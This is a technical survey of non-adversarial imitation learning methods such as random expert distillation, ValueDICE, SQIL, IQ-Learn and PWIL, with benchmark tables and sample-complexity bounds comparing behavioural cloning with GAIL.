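GAIL and AIRL train a policy against a discriminator that keeps changing, so behaviour that scored well in one round can score badly in the next. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, saw this on a simulated driving task, where GAIL's policy would learn to avoid an obstacle, then often lose the skill after the next discriminator update.

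The alternation also takes time and data. *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Ciosek, 2021) timed 500,000 steps on the simulated robot Hopper. GAIL took 214 minutes, while the same reinforcement learning algorithm with a fixed reward took 99. GAIL also needs new interaction with the environment for every policy update.

Researchers have tried to avoid adversarial training by fixing the reward in advance, learning a value function instead of a reward, or minimising a distance that has an explicit formula. The label "non-adversarial" is loose, because some of these methods still alternate between two networks and one still trains a classifier.

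### A reward of 1 for demonstrated pairs

The simplest fixed reward is 1 for every state-action pair in the demonstrations and 0 for all other pairs. In the two-state world, where the expert switches from A to B and stays there, the expert earns 10. The learner that leaves A only half the time earns $0.909+8.182=9.09$, and an agent that always stays in A earns nothing.

Ciosek proves that maximising this reward works if the expert is deterministic. He uses the long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. A learner that earns $1-\kappa$ per step departs from the demonstrated pairs on a fraction $\kappa$ of its steps. After each departure, it may take some time to return to the expert's usual mix of states, as measured by the expert's mixing time $\tau$. For any true reward between 0 and 1, the learner's average falls short of the expert's by at most $\kappa(1+4\tau)$. With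 $\kappa=0.01$ and $\tau=10$ this is 0.41, so the guarantee is weak when the expert's behaviour mixes slowly. It also requires a lot of data, with 8 billion demonstrated steps needed to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1 for 100 states and $\tau=10$.

The method fails for a noisy expert. If the expert leaves A only half the time, both actions in A appear in the demonstrations and earn 1. An agent that stays in A forever then earns 10, the same as the expert. Ciosek points out that no fixed reward can solve this with ordinary reinforcement learning, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. With an entropy bonus, the reward $\log\pi_E(a|s)$ would work, but computing it requires the expert's policy. Coherent soft imitation learning takes roughly this approach. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) describes it as fitting a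 policy by maximum likelihood, extracting a reward by comparing that policy with a reference policy, and training a new policy on that reward.

In continuous state spaces, an agent almost never repeats a demonstrated state-action pair exactly, so Ciosek used a reward of 1 minus the squared distance to the nearest demonstrated pair. His proof doesn't cover this reward. On four simulated robots, the method did about as well as GAIL and the other methods he tested, all built on the same reinforcement learning algorithm, and it needed fewer demonstrations on Ant.

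### Estimating where the expert goes

Random expert distillation, the method of Wang and colleagues, replaces the nearest-neighbour distance with a neural network's prediction error. A target network $f$ with random, frozen weights turns each state-action pair into a vector. A second network $\hat f$ learns to reproduce those vectors, but only on the expert's pairs. The reward is

$$r(s,a)=e^{-\sigma\|\hat f(s,a)-f(s,a)\|^2},$$

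with $\sigma$ chosen so that most demonstrated pairs score close to 1. The prediction is accurate near the demonstrations and usually poor elsewhere, so unfamiliar behaviour earns little.

With four demonstrations per task, the average scores were:

| Task | GAIL | Random expert distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,626 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,516 | 3,072 |
| Reacher | −32 | −10 |
| Walker | 4,878 | 4,481 |
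| Ant | 3,187 | 3,553 |

The GAIL scores are identical to those in Ho and Ermon's 2016 paper and appear to be taken from it. The fixed reward gave much steadier results on Walker, with a standard deviation of 21 compared with GAIL's 2,848. But on HalfCheetah and Ant, training with it had to start from a cloned policy, which GAIL did not need.

On the driving task, with a single human demonstration, random expert distillation covered an average distance of 4,825 before a collision, out of a possible 7,485. Behavioral cloning covered 1,033 and GAIL 795. The comparison favors random expert distillation because Wang and colleagues gave it an extra penalty for ending an episode far from the demonstrations and did not give GAIL one.

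An energy-based model estimates how often the expert visits each state-action pair. It learns an energy $E(s,a)$ such that the probability of the expert visiting a pair is proportional to $e^{-E(s,a)}$, and $-E$ can serve as the reward. Score-based models, including the diffusion models used to generate images, learn the gradient of the log-probability instead, usually after adding noise to the data.

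Matching the expert's distribution by minimising the reverse KL divergence means averaging $\log p_\pi-\log p_E$ over the learner's visits, but a fixed reward of $\log p_E$ omits the learner's own distribution. The noisy expert from the earlier example spends 9.1% of its discounted time on each action in A and 81.8% on staying in B. Under the reward $\log p_E$, this expert earns $-6.00$, while a learner that goes straight to B earns $-4.20$. The reward therefore pushes the learner towards whatever the expert does most often and away from the rest. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) estimates both distributions, so its reward is no longer fixed.

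### Away from the demonstrations

A fixed estimate is trained only on expert behaviour, so its values elsewhere depend on how the network extrapolates. Often the reward is close to zero everywhere the untrained policy goes, which gives the policy no signal for how to improve. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is why HalfCheetah and Ant needed to start from a policy trained by behavioural cloning, since GAIL's changing reward may encourage exploration. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation* warns of problems when the starting policy is far from the expert, and *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) found that performance suffers when demonstrations are sparse.

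The estimate can also be too high. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a small prediction error doesn't prove that the expert visits a state-action pair, and they suggest averaging over several random targets to make accidental agreement less likely. If a policy finds a region where the reward is mistakenly high, it can keep collecting that reward indefinitely, whereas GAIL's discriminator would train on those visits and lower the reward. The reward of random expert distillation also lies between 0 and 1, so it has the same survival bonus as GAIL's.

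### ValueDICE: removing the learner's samples

Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, wanted to match the expert's distribution without collecting new data for every update. Their method, ValueDICE, starts from a formula for the reverse KL divergence between the scaled occupancy measures:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi\|p_E)=\max_x\;\mathbb{E}_{p_\pi}[x(s,a)]-\log\mathbb{E}_{p_E}\bigl[e^{x(s,a)}\bigr].$$

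The best $x$ is $\log(p_\pi/p_E)$ plus a constant, so it acts as a cost. The first average is the difficult one, because it needs samples from the current policy. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore write $x$ in terms of another function $\nu$:

$$x(s,a)=\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}[\nu(s',a')],$$

where $a'$ is the learner's action in the next state. Over a whole trajectory the terms cancel as they do in potential shaping, and only the start is left. The problem becomes

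$$\min_\pi\max_\nu\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s_0,a_0)]-\log\mathbb{E}_{p_E}\bigl[e^{\nu(s,a)-\gamma\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]}\bigr].$$

ValueDICE needs only demonstrations and starting states, so it can train without interacting with the environment. It learns a function $\nu$ of states and actions that, at its optimum, equals the learner's expected future cost. The policy can therefore improve by choosing actions with a low $\nu$, without a separate reward or reinforcement learning algorithm.

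ValueDICE still has two players, and in practice it alternates their updates as GAIL does. *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) also points out that the objective takes the logarithm of an average, which biases gradients estimated from small batches of data. Kostrikov and colleagues knew of this bias and found that it made little difference in their tests. They also mixed old experience into both distributions, with a weight of 10%, to cover more states. They argue that exact imitation remains optimal, while Sun and colleagues object that the mixing changes the problem. Both are right, because exact imitation is still optimal when the learner can achieve it, but when it can't, a different policy may minimise the mixed divergence.

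The change of variables also depends on an assumption about how the data were generated. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) tested ValueDICE on HalfCheetah with demonstrations from several reinforcement learning algorithms and found that it was sensitive to the choice of algorithm and sometimes failed to learn the expert's policy.

In Kostrikov and colleagues' own experiments, ValueDICE matched or beat *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* on every task except Walker when given one demonstration. With ten, ValueDICE improved, but so did plain behavioral cloning, which by then recovered the expert's performance. They also tested ValueDICE in a small environment with states arranged in a ring, giving demonstrations for only three states. It learned to head back towards those states from all the others, where cloning would have had no data.

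### SQIL: labels instead of a discriminator

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) uses ordinary Q-learning with an entropy bonus and changes only the data. It puts the demonstrations in the replay buffer with a reward of 1, adds the learner's own experience with a reward of 0, and draws each training batch equally from the two. Because the demonstrations are already in the buffer, the learner can learn from a demonstrated state without first reaching it.

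This looks like Ciosek's reward, but it behaves differently, because a pair that both the expert and the learner visit gets both labels. If the learner's half of the data came only from its current policy, the average reward would be

$$\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

Ciosek derives this expression to show that SQIL's reward is not stationary, even though SQIL has no discriminator network. The expression equals the output of GAIL's best discriminator, so on the expert's state-action pairs it falls towards 1/2 as the learner improves. Reddy and colleagues recommend stopping training once the loss reaches its minimum.

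SQIL is also closely related to a regularised form of behavioural cloning, though it has no convergence guarantee. As in maximum entropy IRL, a Q-function determines a policy. It also implies a reward, $Q(s,a)-\gamma\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. Behavioural cloning fits the policy without constraining the implied reward, so $Q$ can take arbitrary values in unfamiliar states. Adding a penalty on the squared implied reward spreads high values from the demonstrated states to states that lead to them. The gradient of this regularised cloning loss is proportional to SQIL's, apart from one term for the value of the starting state.

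### IQ-Learn: one function for reward and policy

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, apply the same implied reward to the full IRL problem. With the regulariser written as a function of the reward, that problem is

$$\max_r\min_\pi\;\sum_{s,a}(\rho_E-\rho_\pi)\,r-H(\pi)-\psi(r).$$

The derivation eliminates first the reward and then the policy:

1. For a policy $\pi$, let $V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s)]$. The Bellman equation $Q=r+\gamma\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')]$ rearranges to
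$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V^\pi(s')].$$
For a fixed policy, every reward has exactly one $Q$ and every $Q$ exactly one reward, so a search over $Q$ covers all rewards.
2. The learner's total reward plus entropy is the value of its starting state, so $\sum\rho_\pi r+H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s_0)]$.
3. Let the regulariser penalise rewards only on the expert's pairs, $\psi(r)=\sum\rho_E\,g(r)$, and define $\phi(r)=r-g(r)$. The objective becomes
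$$\sum_{s,a}\rho_E\,\phi\bigl(Q-\gamma\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')]\bigr)-\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s_0)].$$
4. The policy now appears only through $V^\pi$, and if $\phi$ is increasing, a higher $V^\pi$ always lowers the objective. The minimising policy is therefore the one with the highest $V^\pi$ in every state, which is $\pi_Q(a|s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$ with $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$.

Substituting this policy leaves a problem in $Q$ alone:

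$$\min_Q\;\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]-\sum_{s,a}\rho_E\,\phi\bigl(Q(s,a)-\gamma\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\bigr).$$

Garg and colleagues prove that the IQ-Learn optimisation problem is convex in $Q$, though not in the weights of a network that represents $Q$. They mostly use $\phi(r)=r-r^2/(4\alpha)$, which penalises large rewards and corresponds to the $\chi^2$ divergence.

If $Q=2$ for the expert's two state-action pairs in the two-state world, $Q=0$ for the others, and $\phi(r)=r$, then $V=\log(e^2+1)=2.127$ in both states, and the policy picks the expert's action 88% of the time. The implied reward is $2-0.9\times2.127=0.086$ for the expert's actions and $-1.914$ for the others. The loss is $2.127-10\times0.086=1.27$.

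Behavioural cloning also gives 1.27, since the expert's 10 discounted visits each have a negative log-likelihood of $-\log0.881=0.127$. The values match because, with $\phi(r)=r$, the Bellman flow constraints turn the IQ-Learn loss into $-\sum\rho_E\log\pi_Q$, so IQ-Learn without a penalty is behavioural cloning. The environment's dynamics affect the solution only through the penalty on the implied reward, much as in SQIL.

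If actions are continuous, a program can't sum over all of them to compute $V$. IQ-Learn then needs a separate policy network and alternates between updating it and $Q$. For any given $Q$ the policy at least has a known target, and soft actor-critic already trains towards it. With a single demonstration, Garg and colleagues report these scores:

| Task | GAIL | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
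| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

On Hopper, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. However, Garg and colleagues say that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and don't transfer easily.

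### Explicit distances

Generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL) replaces the discriminator with a kernel, a fixed formula for the similarity of two state-action pairs. A pair's reward is its average similarity to the expert's pairs minus its average similarity to the learner's. If the kernel is 1 for identical pairs and 0 otherwise, the reward is $p_E-p_\pi$. For the half-switching learner in the two-state world, this gives $-0.091$ for staying in A, 0.009 for switching and 0.082 for staying in B. The reward still changes with the learner, but it needs no training. Comparing each new pair with all the stored ones is slow. In Ciosek's timing test, GMMIL took 449 minutes, more than twice as long as GAIL, even though he compared each pair with only its nearest neighbours.

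PWIL (primal Wasserstein imitation learning, 2020) uses the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. In the two-state world, suppose changing either the state or the action counts as a distance of 1. The learner spends 9.1% of its time staying in A, and that share has to move a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.091. Finding the matching with the least movement requires the whole trajectory, so PWIL matches steps greedily. Each learner step uses up the nearest expert state-action pairs that are still available, and the reward falls as their distance grows. Greedy matching can require more movement than the best matching, so its total is an upper bound on the true distance. Because the learner uses up the expert's pairs, it can't earn a high reward by staying near one of them, as it can with Ciosek's nearest-neighbour reward.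 Garg and colleagues class PWIL as non-adversarial.

### An upper bound on the reverse KL divergence

Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, keep the classifier but change what the policy optimises. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the current policy. For any new policy $\pi$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi\|p_E)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi\|p_{\tilde\pi})-\mathbb{E}_{p_\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{p_E}{p_{\tilde\pi}}\right].$$

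The classifier estimates the log-ratio on the right. The other term is hard to compute, but it can't exceed the divergence between whole trajectories, which depends only on the action probabilities. Replacing it with the trajectory divergence gives an upper bound that is exact at $\pi=\tilde\pi$, so any policy that lowers the bound also lowers the true divergence, however large the step. Arenz and Neumann show that AIRL optimises their objective and conclude that AIRL doesn't need small policy steps.

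Arenz and Neumann weight the penalty incorrectly. The trajectory divergence is the discounted sum of the differences between the two policies at each step, but they multiply that sum by $1-\gamma$, which makes the penalty too small to give an upper bound. Suppose the expert leaves A half the time and the current policy leaves it 90% of the time, so the true divergence is 0.060. The policy that minimises their objective leaves A about 22% of the time and lowers the supposed bound to $-0.057$. An upper bound on a divergence can't be negative, and the true divergence has doubled to 0.123. Removing the factor repairs the proof, but with $\gamma=0.9$ it makes the penalty ten times as large, which again holds the policy close to the previous one. This argument therefore doesn't establish that AIRL converges, although it may.

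Arenz and Neumann also built a variant of ValueDICE on the same principle. It took 10,000 policy steps per round, whereas ValueDICE worked best with one, and it appeared to do better than both ValueDICE and behavioral cloning. At those settings, it learned nothing unless it started from a cloned policy. They stress that they wanted to show a different way of working, not a practical advantage.

### How the methods compare

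In 2021, *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* compared seven methods with the same code and an equal budget for tuning. One of them, DRIL, rewards actions on which several cloned policies agree. The average scores over five runs were:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |
| Behavioural cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
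| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| AIRL | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |
| FAIRL | 499 | −1,411 | 497 | 519 |
| Random expert distillation | 403 | −1,374 | 641 | 548 |
| DRIL | 414 | −1,416 | 762 | 591 |

The paper mainly recommended considering non-adversarial methods. The scores support this for GMMIL and cloning, but the two methods with fixed rewards were not clearly better than the adversarial methods, and on HalfCheetah they were among the worst. GMMIL also needed over 10 gigabytes of memory, about ten times as much as the other methods.

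The test provides only weak support for a general conclusion. The demonstrations came from a partly trained agent, and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, scored only 536 on Walker even with the true reward, so it probably limited every method that used it. The comparison did not include ValueDICE, SQIL, IQ-Learn or PWIL.

A 2025 test by Chirra and colleagues points the other way. They compared cloning and IQ-Learn with adversarial training on the reward formula that their language-model search had found. In normalised scores:

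| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| IQ-Learn | −0.32 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial, discovered reward | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.72 | 0.97 |

IQ-Learn scored below cloning on all four robots, although on Walker the gap was within the margin of error. Chirra and colleagues used the official IQ-Learn code, and they cite two papers from 2024 that report the same problem. These results are hard to reconcile with the near-expert scores that Garg and colleagues reported for robots with the same names. Garg and colleagues had to tune the weight on entropy, and sensitivity to that setting may explain part of the difference. Either way, removing the discriminator has not made training reliably stable.

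*Trust Region Reward Optimization* describes a newer method, successor feature matching, which trains a policy so that its predicted future visits match the expert's. This is close to Abbeel and Ng's older feature matching, with the predictions made from each state. The paper also counts Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and maximum entropy IRL as adversarial because they adjust a reward against a policy trained to maximise it, though neither trains a discriminator in GAIL's sense.

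## How many demonstrations are needed, compared with direct copying

Behavioural cloning can do badly when demonstrations are few or incomplete, or when the learner can't represent the expert's policy. Otherwise, it often needs no more demonstrations than an adversarial method such as GAIL, and it needs no practice in the environment. The mathematics therefore supports a weaker claim than the usual argument for GAIL, which is that a cloned policy's mistakes compound over a long task, while a policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure avoids this.

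### How one mistake can cost a whole episode

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound for direct copying. It applies to a deterministic expert and episodes of $T$ steps, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. If a cloned policy picks the wrong action with average probability $\varepsilon$ in the expert's states, its expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$.

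The learner does exactly what the expert does until its first wrong action. The chance of any wrong action in $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$, and the loss over the rest of the episode is at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives the bound.

Suppose an agent follows a path along a cliff, and a wrong step sends it to the bottom for the rest of the episode, where it loses 1 per step. If it errs with probability $\varepsilon=0.001$ at every step, its expected loss is 0.055 over 10 steps and 4.9 over 100, so a task ten times as long has 89 times the loss. The loss is greatest when all the mistakes come at the start. A learner that falls at the first step in 10% of episodes and never errs later still has an average error of 0.001 over 100 steps, but its expected loss is $0.1\times100=10$, which is exactly $T^2\varepsilon$. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses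 a task of this kind, called CLIFF.

The loss grows this fast because the mistake is permanent. In the two-state world, by contrast, a learner that wrongly stays in A can switch at the next step, so each mistake loses about one step. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, which introduced DAgger, proves a bound of $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards, and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the learner's own states. For a car that drifts slightly out of its lane, $u$ is a few steps. At the cliff, $u$ is close to $T$, so the bound is again quadratic in $T$.

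### A linear bound for a stricter kind of error

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, compared cloning and GAIL in discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, where $1/(1-\gamma)$ takes the place of $T$. For rewards between −1 and 1, the shortfall in return is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{clone}}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{2\sqrt2}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{JS}}}.$$

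Here $\varepsilon_{\text{clone}}$ is the KL divergence between the expert's and learner's action probabilities, averaged over the states the expert visits, with the expert's distribution as the first argument. GAIL's bound uses $\varepsilon_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their scaled occupancy measures.

Both bounds apply to any policy, so we can try them on the two-state learner that leaves A only half the time. Its $\varepsilon_{\text{clone}}$ is $0.1\times\log2=0.069$ and its $\varepsilon_{\text{JS}}$ is 0.033. With $\gamma=0.9$, the first bound is 74.5, which is useless because no two policies can differ by more than 20. The second bound is 5.1, and the true shortfall is at most 1.8 under any such reward.

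The learner is the same in both calculations, so the better bound doesn't mean that GAIL would have found a better policy. A small occupancy mismatch is harder to achieve than a small action error because the mismatch includes the time the learner spends in the wrong states. The cliff learner that falls in 10% of episodes has an action error of 0.001, but it spends about 10% of its time at the bottom. To reduce its occupancy mismatch to 0.001, it would have to fall only once in 1,000 episodes. Swamy and colleagues likewise note that when mistakes are permanent, keeping the mismatch constant on longer tasks can require an action error that shrinks in proportion to $1/T$.

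Xu and colleagues also give a bound for finite data:

$$\text{shortfall}\le\frac{\|r\|_{\mathcal D}}{1-\gamma}\,(\text{approximation}+\text{estimation}+\text{optimisation}).$$

The approximation error is the mismatch that remains under the best available policy. The estimation error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of recorded state-action pairs, and rises with the variety of functions the discriminator can represent. The optimisation error is how far training stopped short of the best policy.

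The factor $\|r\|_{\mathcal D}$ measures how hard it is to build the true reward from the available discriminators, as a weighted sum of them plus a constant. If no such combination equals the true reward, the theorem doesn't apply. For example, a discriminator that can only output constants gives every policy the same score as the expert. A richer class of discriminators makes $\|r\|_{\mathcal D}$ smaller but needs more data. In the paper's tests, a moderate gradient penalty on the discriminator worked better than a very strong one or none, which fits this trade-off.

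The theorem takes the optimisation error as given. It doesn't show that GAIL's alternating updates make that error small, and GAIL's training often oscillates. In experiments on three simulated robots with three demonstrations each, cloning fell behind GAIL as the discount factor approached 1. With many demonstrations, cloning was competitive.

### Where the learner can see its mistakes

Swamy and colleagues extend this comparison to most imitation methods. Their starting point is moment matching, a general form of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. A moment is the average of some function over a policy's behaviour, and the guarantees hold only if the functions include the true reward or the action values that follow from it. The methods differ in which functions they match and in whose states:

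| What the learner matches | Practice needed | Expert must answer queries | Worst-case shortfall | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, over each policy's own states | Yes | No | $\varepsilon T$ | GAIL |
| Action values, in the expert's states | No | No | $\varepsilon T^2$ | Cloning, ValueDICE |
| The expert's action values, in the learner's states | Yes | Yes | $\varepsilon uT$ | DAgger |

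The shortfalls omit constant factors. $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error in each matching problem, so it means something different in each row. Each row also relies on the assumption that an algorithm can find a nearly optimal solution.

An occupancy-matching objective is not enough by itself to avoid the quadratic bound, as ValueDICE's place in the table shows. ValueDICE minimizes a divergence between occupancy measures, but when it trains on demonstrations alone, it has no data on where the learner's mistakes lead.

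In their tests on two simulated robots, cloning recovered the best policy once it had enough data, which suggests that mistakes compounded little in those tests. On HalfCheetah, their own reward-matching method needed far fewer demonstrations than cloning.

### Counting demonstrations instead of mistakes

These worst-case bounds don't measure how likely cloning is to produce a bad policy. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) notes that on Ross and Bagnell's own example, cloning recovers the expert's return exactly from a single demonstration. The example shows how much return a policy can lose at a given error rate, but cloning wouldn't make those errors.

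When the expert is deterministic, cloning's expected shortfall is at most about $ST^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $S$ is the number of states, and the policy may follow a different rule at each of the $T$ steps. For a stochastic expert, the bound is larger by only a factor of $\log N$.

They also prove that, without knowing the dynamics, no method can improve on $ST^2/N$ in the worst case. This holds even for a learner that runs $N$ episodes in the environment and can ask the expert what to do at every step, so DAgger has no worst-case advantage over cloning. In a state it has never visited, the learner knows neither the expert's action nor where any action leads, and in some tasks a wrong guess ruins the rest of the episode.

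A learner that knows the dynamics can do better. Their algorithm MIMIC-MD copies the expert in the demonstrated states. Elsewhere, it chooses actions that bring its visits as close as possible to the expert's. For a deterministic expert its shortfall is at most about

$$\min\left\{T\sqrt{S/N},\;ST^{3/2}/N\right\},$$

while no method can guarantee less than about $ST/N$. With 100 states, 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, and ignoring constants, cloning's bound is 100, or the whole episode. MIMIC-MD's is 10 and the lower limit is 1.

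These limits are consistent with the linear bounds for GAIL because they concern different resources. GAIL can practise without limit, which can reveal the dynamics, so the limit for known dynamics is more relevant to it. This doesn't show that GAIL reaches MIMIC-MD's rate, since MIMIC-MD is a different algorithm.

### Cloning whole episodes

In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra proved that cloning can also avoid error that grows quadratically with episode length. They analysed the ordinary log loss, $-\sum\log\pi(a|s)$, and measured error over whole episodes instead of single steps.

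A simplified version of the argument uses a deterministic expert and a list of $M$ deterministic policies that includes the expert's. Let $q$ be the probability that a policy departs from the expert at least once in an episode. Its shortfall is then at most $qT$. The chance that it still agrees with all $N$ demonstrations is $(1-q)^N$, which is at most $e^{-qN}$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy on the list that agrees with all the demonstrations has

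$$q\le\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{N},\qquad\text{and a shortfall of at most}\qquad\frac{T\log(M/\delta)}{N}.$$

With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$, $q$ is at most 1.7%, and the shortfall over 100 steps is at most 1.7. If we treated the same 1.7% as an error rate per step, Ross and Bagnell's bound would be 168, more than the largest possible shortfall for an episode. The cliff learner illustrates the difference. If a deterministic policy falls from a tenth of the starting positions, about 100 of the 1,000 demonstrations contradict it, so cloning would reject it.

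This result agrees with the limit Rajaraman and colleagues found. With $A$ actions and a separate rule for each step, there are $A^{ST}$ deterministic policies, so $\log M=ST\log A$ and the bound is again proportional to $T^2$. If one rule serves for all steps, $\log M$ is only $S\log A$, so the quadratic growth with separate rules comes from having $T$ times as much to learn.

Policies that respond to the whole history can have the same problem. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) proves that training on longer stretches of each recording exposes the learner to more histories, which raises the policy's effective complexity and the amount of data it needs. It also derives conditions under which training on shorter stretches gives a better guarantee.

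Foster, Block and Misra's result assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy and that the recordings are complete. If a recording keeps only one step in 20, it will usually not show that a policy departs from the expert once per episode. GAIL's 2016 comparison with cloning used only about 50 state-action pairs per demonstration, so it is weak evidence about cloning from complete recordings. When Foster, Block and Misra tested cloning in two environments, one of them an Atari game, its shortfall did not grow with the horizon.

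### When the learner can't copy the expert

A learner may be unable to represent the expert's policy, for instance because the expert sees something that the learner doesn't. It then has to make some mistakes, and supervised learning doesn't teach it which ones have the worst consequences. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues for practice in the environment, because the learner sees the states that its own policy reaches and can learn to recover from mistakes.

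Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which an agent moves along three rows and earns a reward as long as it stays in the top two. The expert always stays in the middle row. Suppose the learner mistakenly moves down at the second step with probability 0.1. If trained by cloning, it would go straight at the first step, as the expert does, and lose an average of 9.9 in reward over 100 steps. A learner that tries both going straight and moving up finds that moving up first is better, because one step down then leaves it in the middle row. It loses no reward, although it copies the expert's actions less closely.

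### The cost of exploration

The number of demonstrations also doesn't measure how much practice the learner needs. Suppose the states form a tree, with two actions at every step and a different state for every sequence of actions. After 20 steps there are 1,048,576 possible end states. If the expert always goes left, cloning needs one demonstration. An IRL algorithm may try a reward that puts a bonus on some other end state, and the reinforcement learning step then has to search the tree for it. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this example to show how much of the exploration is unnecessary.

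Swamy and colleagues prove in their 2023 paper that standard IRL can need a number of interactions proportional to $A^T$ just to come within half the best possible return of the expert. Their remedy is to start practice from states in the demonstrations. One of their algorithms, MMDP, works backwards from the last step:

1. Put the agent in a state that the expert reached at step $t$.
2. Try a random action, then follow the policies already trained for the later steps.
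3. After many such trials, choose the policy for step $t$ whose results a discriminator can least tell from the expert's.
4. Move back to step $t-1$ and repeat.

The number of interactions for each step then grows only as $T^3A^2/\varepsilon^2$, apart from a logarithmic factor for the size of the policy and reward classes. But the shortfall can again be as large as $\varepsilon T^2$, because the learner practises from the expert's states and may reach different ones when it acts alone. The practical algorithm, FILTER, mixes starts from the expert's states with ordinary ones, and it was more efficient than standard IRL on simulated control tasks. It needs an environment that can start in the middle of an episode, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but hard with a walking robot.

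A less demanding option is to put the demonstrations in the learner's replay buffer, as SQIL does. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* found that this made an off-policy IRL method converge significantly faster on four simulated robots. With this change, the method reached 90% of the expert's return after 0.7 to 1.5 million steps.

Starting from a cloned policy can also reduce exploration, but Orsini and colleagues found that an untrained discriminator quickly ruins the policy. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) pretrains the reward as well. Its analysis uses a smoothed form of cloning that adds 1 to the count of each action. If there are two actions and the expert took the same one on all 98 visits to a state, that action gets a probability of 99/100. In a state that the expert never visited, each action gets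 1/2. The bound on the cloned policy's error in a state shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of recorded visits, so most of the remaining learning is in states that the expert rarely reached.

### Demonstrations and practice together

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, compare how much data different methods need to bring the shortfall below some level $\Delta$. The comparison leaves out the horizon and the complexity of the problem:

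| Method | Expert | Demonstrations | Practice episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, finitely many states | Any | $1/\Delta$ | 0 |
| Cloning with log loss, general policies | Deterministic | $1/\Delta$ | 0 |
| Cloning with log loss, general policies | Any | $1/\Delta^2$ | 0 |
| Adversarial (MB-TAIL), finitely many states | Deterministic | $1/\Delta$ | $1/\Delta^2$ |
| Adversarial (OPT-AIL and MB-AIL), general policies | Any | $1/\Delta^2$ | $1/\Delta^2$ |

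Halving the shortfall takes twice as much data at a rate of $1/\Delta$ and four times as much at $1/\Delta^2$. By this measure, the adversarial methods in the table need no fewer demonstrations than cloning, and they also need interaction with the environment. Any advantage must come from the omitted factors, such as the dependence on the horizon. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the results for cloning rule out any general claim that imitation requires interaction.

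Their own algorithm needs amounts of demonstrations and practice that both scale as $1/\Delta$, even when the expert acts at random. It penalises large rewards and policies that move away from a reference policy. These penalties make the objective curved near its optimum, where an error of size $x$ changes the objective by only about $x^2$. With $N$ samples, sampling errors shrink as $1/\sqrt N$, so their effect on the objective shrinks as $1/N$.

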